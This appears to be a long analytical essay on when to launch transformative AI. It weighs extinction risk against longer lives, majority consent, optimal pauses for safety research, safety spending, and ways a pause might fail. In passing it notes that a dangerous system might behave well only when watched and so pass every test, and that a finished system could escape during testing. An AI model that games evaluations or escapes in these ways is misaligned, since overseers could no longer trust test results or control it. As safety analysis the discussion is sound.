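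Whether *The Paradox of Doom* can justifiably ignore ordinary mortality depends on whose welfare counts. The paper assumes that AI doesn't change population growth, so longer lives must come with fewer births. A planner who takes the total view then gains nothing from the extra years, as with the fixed population in the previous section, and only extinction risk matters. But treating births as a substitute for longer lives is unfair to people now alive, because it counts their own deaths as no loss. The paper itself shows that a selfish individual gives equal weight to the risks of ordinary death and extinction.

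Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that society may dislike extinction more than the equivalent individual risk. They suggest that this would simply add to the discount rate, which they vary from 0.2% to 5%. But a higher discount rate makes later years count for less and hardly penalizes an immediate catastrophe. In their results with a curvature of 1.5 and 30% growth, raising the rate from 1% to 5% increases the acceptable risk from 0.22% to 0.28%. An aversion to extinction should reduce the acceptable risk, so the planner needs a separate penalty like k.

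### Who gains and who loses

Even if deaths in an extinction are as bad in total as the same number of separate deaths, the risk of launching AI would not be equally worth taking for everyone. The old and the sick have fewer years to lose than the young, and less time to wait for a safer launch.

Bostrom thinks fairness is a reason to launch transformative AI sooner. On a prioritarian view, a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. A prioritarian would rather give a hundred dollars to a poor person than to a rich one, even if it helped both equally. If people who will soon die, or who live in poverty or misery, are among the worst off, their interest in an early launch should count for more.

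Poor people tend to have less to lose than rich people and less time to wait. Poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom argues that their shorter life expectancy outweighs this. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap is smaller, but still present, in the average years that living people have left.

Suppose half of humanity has ten years left and half has sixty, with a 3% time preference. If everyone's interests count equally, the cutoff for Bostrom's 1,400-year life is 55%. Giving the older group double weight raises it to 62%, and giving the younger group double weight lowers it to 48%. Which group gets priority affects the cutoff less than the discount rate or the length of life that AI could offer.

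Many people would give the extra weight to the young. The "fair innings" view, which Bostrom traces to the philosopher John Harris and the health economist Alan Williams, holds that everyone has a claim to a normal span of life, which someone who dies at 85 has had but someone who dies at 25 has not. Scarce medicine should therefore go first to people who would otherwise die young. For AI, this is a reason not to risk the lives of the young for treatments that the old need most urgently.

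Bostrom distinguishes the fair innings view from the "full cup" view, which he rejects, that years beyond about 70 have little value to anyone. Fair innings is about how one person's share of life compares with other people's. If everyone normally lived to 500, a fair share would presumably grow to match. So a defender of fair innings can agree that a 90-year-old would benefit enormously from rejuvenation and still think that a 20-year-old has a stronger claim.

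Bostrom uses an example to answer the idea that the years a person has already lived weaken their claim. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a disease that will kill each of them at 30, and there is only one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. Bostrom finds it implausible that the 10-year-old should have priority merely for having lived less so far. The example is persuasive, but it doesn't refute the fair innings view, which gives the two patients equal claims because both would die at the same age without the drug.

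He then considers giving priority to people whose whole lives will be shortest. If recent gains in life expectancy continue in rich countries, he thinks people around 80 may have the shortest total lives on average, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress. This depends on the pace of progress. If American death rates fall as the Social Security Administration's actuaries project, a 40-year-old with 40 years left at present rates will live to about 83 on average, while a man who is already 80 can expect to reach about 88. Priority to shorter lives would then favor the 40-year-old.

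The larger difficulty is that Bostrom identifies the worst off by looking at a world without AI. A failed launch would create a new group of unfortunate people, because a child killed at five would have had a far shorter life than almost anyone who now dies of old age. A planner who gives priority to short lives in every possible outcome must count those deaths heavily, which weakens the prioritarian case for speed. Saving the old can outweigh those deaths only when success is very likely or the gain in life is enormous.

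If the planner gives extra weight to the old, their concern for the younger people they love also counts for more. Bostrom thinks this would favor a slightly later launch.

### Majority consent

Haggstrom objects that Bostrom calculates what would be good for people without asking whether they agree. He guesses that if you asked an average person what risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would think the question mad rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Haggstrom calls it paternalism to reply that people misunderstand their own interests. He opposes only the kind of paternalism that would offer people very long lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone.

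His alternative, set out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), is to insist on informed consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a complete ban, which he concedes may be too strict. He asks that at least a solid majority of the world's population consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent.

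Bostrom could answer that he has described people's interests and has not claimed a right to act on them. He writes in the paper that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it does not settle who should decide.

A stronger answer is that refusal also imposes deaths on people who have not agreed to them. About 62 million people die each year. If a majority of healthy people voted to wait, some of the old and sick would lose their only chance of a much longer life. Haggstrom's rule favors the present situation even though no one has voted for it. One defense of this is that extinction is irreversible, whereas a majority that decides to wait can change its mind, though it cannot bring back those who died in the meantime.

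Majority consent might not protect the people with most to lose either, and so might not make the launch fair. If everyone voted according to Bostrom's formula, with realistic death rates and a 3% time preference, a person with 40 years left would accept a risk of up to 31% for the 1,400-year life. A majority might therefore approve a gamble that most young adults opposed, and children would have no vote.

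Consent must also be informed, and experts cannot tell voters what they would be agreeing to. Growiec and Prettner collect estimates of the risk that range from zero (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to nearly 100% (Yudkowsky). Bostrom notes that people's stated preferences may differ from their interests because they hold different beliefs about the danger and about how good life would be afterwards. Two people who agree about how much risk a longer life is worth could still vote in opposite ways.

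In practice there may be no vote. Growiec and Prettner expect the decision to be made by a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers, they suggest, show an unusually low aversion to this kind of risk. Competition could also push these leaders into a gamble they would rather avoid. Haggstrom similarly worries that Amodei's view of his own role in history might lead him to go ahead without asking everyone else.

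Surveys suggest that a vote to develop superintelligence would be hard to win, at least in the United States. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2025. Nearly two-thirds thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until scientists could show it was safe and controllable, or should ever develop it. Only about 5% supported fast development without regulation. But the survey did not offer people longer lives in return for a stated risk. An 80-year-old who wants developers to prove that AI is safe might answer differently if the proof would take twenty years.

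## When the risk can be lowered by waiting or spending

A planner can use a risk cutoff only to choose between launching an AI now and never launching it. If safety research can make the AI less dangerous, the planner can also launch it later. With Jones's cutoff of 29%, a planner choosing between now and never would launch at a risk of 20%. But the same planner should wait if two more years of work would lower the risk to 5%.

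### How long to wait

Waiting has a cost, because people die in the meantime. Bostrom weighs these deaths against the fall in extinction risk, counting only people now alive. As in his simplest model, everyone's yearly chance of dying is 2.5% before the launch (m₀) and about 0.07% after a successful one (m₁). A launch today would kill everyone with probability p₀, and safety work lowers that probability at a continuous rate r. If the launch comes after t years, people can expect to live this many more years:

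(1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀ × e^(−rt)) ÷ m₁

The first term covers the years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The total is highest when the wait is:

t* = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once.

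Suppose a launch today carries a 50% risk and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, which makes r about 0.105. People should then wait about 9.4 years and launch at a risk of about 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, they should wait only about eight months. The formula gives these waits for other rates of progress:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
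|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The optimal wait is longest when the starting risk is high and progress in lowering it is moderately fast. If progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile unless the starting risk is extreme, while a short wait is enough when progress is very fast.

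The risk at which people should launch, (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r), does not depend on the initial risk. With progress of 10% a year, it is always 19%, because below that level another year of research would save fewer lives than would be lost by waiting.

A planner who counts later generations would wait for a much lower risk. If other disasters pose a 0.1% risk of extinction each year that the AI would remove, and the risk from launching the AI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the trade-off in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* justifies waiting about 38 years, until the launch risk is about 1%.

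### Impatience and the quality of later life

Discounting the future lengthens the optimal wait, because the distant centuries of life that a launch could bring count for less. For a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom finds an optimal wait of 10.4 years at a discount rate of 1.5%, 11.3 years at 3% and 12.5 years at 5%.

A better life after the launch shortens the wait, but only up to a point. The more wonderful that life would be, the more it matters to reach it alive, and safety research improves the odds. With a 3% time preference, people should still wait 3.6 years even if life after the launch were infinitely better. The table shows how the assumptions combine for the same starting risk and rate of progress:

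| Assumptions | Wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| No time preference | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Time preference of 3% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| The same, with life twice as good after launch | 6.7 years | 25% |
| The same, with curvature of 0.26 in the value of extra years | 8.4 years | 21% |

When life after the launch is twice as good, impatience shortens the wait instead of lengthening it. The wait falls from 7.7 years with a time preference of 1.5% to 5.7 years with 5%, because impatient people dislike putting off the better years.

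### Safety research before and after the system exists

Safety research may not proceed at a steady pace. Until developers build a superintelligent system, researchers must study weaker ones and hope that the lessons carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects progress to be very rapid for the first weeks or months, then fast for about a year, moderate for several more years, and slow after that.

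Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 50% when the system is ready, and that it falls at a rate of 90% a year for three months, 50% a year for the next twelve and 10% a year after that. Waiting for progress of 10% a year is worthwhile only while the risk is above 19%. The risk is down to 14% after fifteen months, when progress slows to that rate, so people should launch then. If the risk began at 80% instead, they should pause for about three years. In Bostrom's own scenarios, the best pause is often of similar length, from a few months to a few years.

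Bostrom also lets the planner change how soon the system arrives. In many scenarios it is best to build it faster than developers otherwise would, so that the period of rapid safety work begins earlier. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until the system exists, then being ready to slow down before using it widely. He hopes that a late pause would also let AI just short of superintelligence help with research on ageing.

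The first half of the phrase partly supports Haggstrom's reading of the paper as a case for acceleration. It relies on the assumptions that developers who have raced to build a system will then stop and study it, and that the extinction risk arrives only at launch. If a finished system could escape during testing, hurrying to build one would make some of the danger arrive sooner.

Test results could help the planner decide whether to launch or keep working. In Bostrom's model of testing, the planner considers seven levels of initial risk equally likely: 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. The work lowers the planner's expected risk from 50% to 40% before the first test. Passing that test lowers it to about 24%, and failing raises it to about 64%.

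The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing its safety tests and wait if it keeps failing them. This improves on any fixed pause, although Bostrom finds only small gains because he assumes the tests are infrequent and rather insensitive. He also assumes that more dangerous systems fail more often. But a dangerous system that behaved well only when researchers were watching would pass every test, and the planner would launch it sooner than if there had been no tests.

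### Better medicine before the launch

People can wait longer for safer AI if ordinary medicine keeps them alive. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. Waiting fifty years for safety research would then lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year wait would at present death rates.

In the extreme case, medicine lowers mortality to 0.07% a year before the launch. Launching the AI then adds no years of life, so without time preference or a gain in quality of life, nobody should launch it while any risk remains. If life would be twice as good after the launch and time preference is 3%, the wait in the main example grows from 6.7 years to about 14. At 1.5%, it grows from 7.7 years to about 19.

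The effect is smaller in Bostrom's scenarios with phases, because most of the safety gains come soon after the system exists. He also considers the opposite possibility, that powerful but not yet superintelligent AI makes the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people make biological weapons. If mortality doubled to 5% a year, the 6.7-year wait would shrink to 3.4 years. He thinks a sudden rise in mortality around that time is more likely than a sudden fall, which favors a short pause.

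### How many people would die during a delay

All these waits depend on how many people die before the launch, and Bostrom's model overstates that number. Its death rate of 2.5% a year would mean about 205 million deaths in a world of 8.2 billion people. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.76% of humanity. The model's rate is higher because it gives everyone the same constant risk of death, whereas most people die late in life.

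The timing formula implies a simple test for one more year of delay. At a current extinction risk of p, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than:

m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

The first term is the share of people who would die during the year but whom a successful launch would have saved. The second is a small credit for the ordinary life that people enjoy while they wait. If the current risk is 10%, a year's delay must lower it by about 2.2 percentage points on Bostrom's figure, but by only 0.6 points on actual deaths. Time preference and a better life after the launch change both numbers:

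| Fall in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay, at a 10% risk | 2.5% die each year | 0.76% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| No time preference | 2.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Time preference of 3% | 1.9 points | 0.3 points |
| The same, with life twice as good after launch | 3.4 points | 1.8 points |

The choice of death rate matters less in the last row because delay is also a loss to everyone who survives it, since their better life starts later.

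Neither death rate is exact for a long delay. People now alive will grow older, so their yearly death rate will rise above 0.76%. Suppose it climbs steadily to 1.2% over twenty years. People with no time preference who face a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year should then wait about 16 years instead of 9.4, and launch at a risk of about 9% instead of 19%. In the example with phases of research, the best pause grows from fifteen months to about seven years. Bostrom's preference for short pauses therefore depends partly on a death rate more than three times the real one.

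### An extra year or two

Bostrom's model can be used to calculate how much the risk must fall to justify the extra year or two of safety work that Amodei wants. If the risk is now 10%, the bottom of Hinton's range, a two-year delay must lower it to below 5.5% using Bostrom's death rate, or below 8.8% using the actual death rate. If the risk is now 20%, the delay must lower it to below 16% or 19%, respectively.

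A delay that halved a 10% risk would therefore be worthwhile on either figure, even for people who care only about those now alive and expect 1,400-year lives. A delay that lowered the risk only to 8% would be worthwhile on actual deaths but not on Bostrom's rate. About 124 million people would die during the two years, but each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million deaths on average, so lowering the risk by two points would prevent about 164 million.

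The required reduction in risk is smaller if AI would extend life by less. In Jones's second model, with γ at 2 and a current risk of 2%, a year's delay must lower the risk by about 0.16 percentage points if AI brings only faster growth, and by about 0.61 points if it also halves mortality. The second reduction is almost four times the first, but it is still small compared with what Amodei hopes to achieve.

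Houlden (2024), in *"The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk": An Extension for EAs*, added pauses to Jones's first model, in which AI raises consumption but does not affect mortality. Houlden first allowed the economy to grow by 2% a year while the AI is switched off. The planner then runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37, assuming near-logarithmic utility, 10% growth from AI and a 1% extinction risk for each year of use.

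Houlden then supposed that AI brings growth of 30%, and that a six-month pause lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause was worthwhile only if the value of extra consumption fell slowly and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9%. In the best case, the pause raised the value of the future by 3.27%. Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause, but reported in August 2025 that a coding error had left some worthwhile pauses out of the original table.

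### Waiting to learn how dangerous the AI is

Delay can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make the AI safer. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showed that adopting a powerful technology later can be best if it might do irreversible harm.

Suppose an AI is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to carry a 40% risk of extinction, and nobody knows which. The average risk is 20%, which is below Jones's 29% cutoff for an AI that brings growth and halves mortality. In Jones's model, launching now would therefore be better than never launching, and would make the future 13% better on average. If researchers could first find out which kind of AI it was, the planner would launch it only if it was safe, which would make the future about 20% better. Waiting would be better than launching immediately even if finding out took 15 years.

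Waiting to learn about an AI's dangers helps only if people can discover them without running it. The planner must also be willing to refuse the AI if the findings are bad, as Bostrom says of his safety tests.

### How much to spend on safety

Spending money might lower the risk without the deaths that a delay would cause. Jones (2025) assumes that people will develop AI and estimates how much they should spend to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones calculates that if the risk falls within the next two decades, people could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year to avoid it.

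That sum is worthwhile only if it removes the whole risk, so Jones adds the effectiveness of spending. In his model, people divide their income between consumption, c, and safety, x, and the extinction risk δ(x) falls as they spend more. If they survive, the rest of their lives has a value of V, which a factor β discounts to the present. The best level of spending satisfies:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

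On the left is the benefit of consuming one more dollar. On the right is the amount by which that dollar would lower the risk if people spent it on safety, multiplied by the value of the life it would protect. Jones rearranges the condition to find s, the share of income that should go to safety:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × (value of remaining life ÷ yearly consumption)

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones considers 0.01 a cautious value. He sets the risk at 1% and the value of life at 180 years of consumption, which gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. The result is proportional to η, which nobody has measured.

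For his main results, Jones assumes that the 1% risk arrives after ten years, that spending could eliminate at most half of it, and that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, people should devote 15.8% of GDP to safety every year for a decade. He then runs 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. In 65% of them, people should spend at least 1% of GDP a year. In a third, they should spend nothing, because the risk is low or money does little to reduce it. Jones leaves future generations out of all these calculations.

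These results do not fit Jones's own value of life. Spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each person, but a year's GDP costs each person $85,000. Even the first dollar, which reduces the risk most, buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so on these numbers people should spend nothing.

The discrepancy seems to arise because people in the model spend money on safety for ten years, and the risk falls accordingly, but the equation counts the cost as only one year of lost consumption. Counting all ten years has the same effect on the answer as dividing the risk by ten, so spending is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4%. In a rough recalculation, some spending is worthwhile in about one in six simulations, compared with two in three in Jones's version.

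The argument for heavy spending still holds if the risk is higher than Jones assumes. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. After the same correction, a 5% risk justifies spending 8.3% of GDP a year for ten years, and a 10% risk justifies 15.8%.

A smaller budget is easier to defend. In slides from August 2025, Jones called it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year. With 340 million Americans and a value of $10 million per life, that sum pays for itself if it lowers extinction risk by about 0.003 percentage points. This calculation does not depend on Jones's model, and it seems plausible that well-run research could lower the risk by that much.

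Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. During the pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He considers the risk from AI at least as large. The comparison shows that people will accept large losses to avoid death, but Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount. People also knew that staying at home would reduce their risk, and they have no equally reliable way to protect themselves from a dangerous AI.

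The prospect of longer life strengthens the case for spending to reduce extinction risk. In Jones's earlier model, growth and halved mortality make the future 41% better, so removing a percentage point of extinction risk is worth 41% more than it would be without those benefits. A planner who would accept a high fixed risk in exchange for longer lives should therefore also be willing to pay more to lower the risk when that is possible.

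AI companies have too little reason to spend money on reducing extinction risk, because most of the people they endanger are neither their owners nor their customers. Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and put the revenue into safety research. He also suggests concentrating on narrower AI, such as systems for medical research.

### Whether faster growth could make people safer

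Richer societies can afford more protection. *Existential Risk and Growth*, written by Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2020 and revised with Philip Trammell in 2024, argues that the world may be in a "time of perils", when people can build extremely dangerous technologies but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth might then improve humanity's chances of survival by shortening this period, even if it made each year more dangerous.

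Suppose the period would last 100 years with a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, or about 9.5% in total. If faster growth halved its length but raised the yearly risk to 0.15%, the total would fall to about 7.2%. If the yearly risk more than doubled, faster growth would make extinction more likely.

The argument applies only partly to AI. Growth from ordinary sources would make people richer before they faced superintelligence, and so more willing to pay for safety. But if the dangerous AI itself produces the growth, people must take most of the risk before they have the extra wealth. Shortening the dangerous period also helps little if most of the danger comes on a single day, as it does in Bostrom's model.

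### How a pause could fail

In the timing models, a planner can choose the launch date freely. In practice, a pause could make matters worse, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways it might do so. If a pause stopped only some developers, work might continue in secret or move to less careful companies and less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could shift AI into military programs with less public oversight. Badly designed rules could keep safety staff busy with paperwork without reducing the danger.

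Supporters of a pause can reply that these are reasons to design it to stop the most dangerous projects too. An ideal pause would do that, but governments have to choose among the pauses they can achieve. If only the most careful developers would obey, the least careful might be the first to build superintelligence.

Bostrom also worries that if chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, developers could build much more powerful systems as soon as it ended, and society would have had no practice with the stages in between. An agreement could limit chips and research as well as training, but that would require more intrusive enforcement. Bostrom fears that strong controls could push the world towards totalitarianism. But governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without having become totalitarian, and the largest data centers are hard to hide. The comparison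 will weaken if dangerous AI can eventually run on ordinary computers.

Other items on the list are political. If campaigners call for a pause too early and no disaster follows, people may ignore later warnings. A campaign could also provoke AI companies into uniting against safety researchers, or drive some of its supporters to violence. But Bostrom accepts that a failed call for a pause might lead governments to fund more safety research as a compromise.

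A temporary pause might also become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut its oldest nuclear reactors for what the government called a three-month moratorium, and they never reopened. Bostrom suggests that people could keep postponing a launch the way a swimmer keeps putting off getting into cold water. If the people in charge were always fairly young and healthy, each new group of leaders might prefer to leave the risk to the next.

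How much these dangers matter depends on the view of longer life. Suppose a two-year pause would halve a 10% risk of extinction if all went well. For people who expect 1,400-year lives and do not discount the future, a 4% chance that the pause outlasted everyone now alive would cancel the benefit. If they instead had a 3% time preference, realistic death rates and no improvement in quality of life, they could accept about a 16% chance of such a long pause.

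If a failed pause would instead raise the extinction risk from 10% to 15%, the pause is worthwhile at actual death rates as long as its chance of failure is below about 38%. At Bostrom's death rate, that chance must be below about 5%. Someone who accepted his list of dangers but used actual death rates could therefore still favor a pause.

Bostrom thinks the least troublesome pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead over competitors to make its system safer. This needs no new regulator, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, shorter than many of the pauses his models recommend.

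A government moratorium could last longer, but there would be more danger that it would create a bureaucracy, exempt the military or become permanent. A worldwide ban with effective inspections would leave fewer places for secret or military work, but it would be the hardest to lift, because no country could continue development and show that the technology was safe. Bostrom also describes a limited agreement between the United States and China, in which both suspend large training runs for a fixed time and inspectors check that their biggest AI centers are idle. That could provide the year or two that Amodei wants even if neither country was far enough ahead to pause alone.
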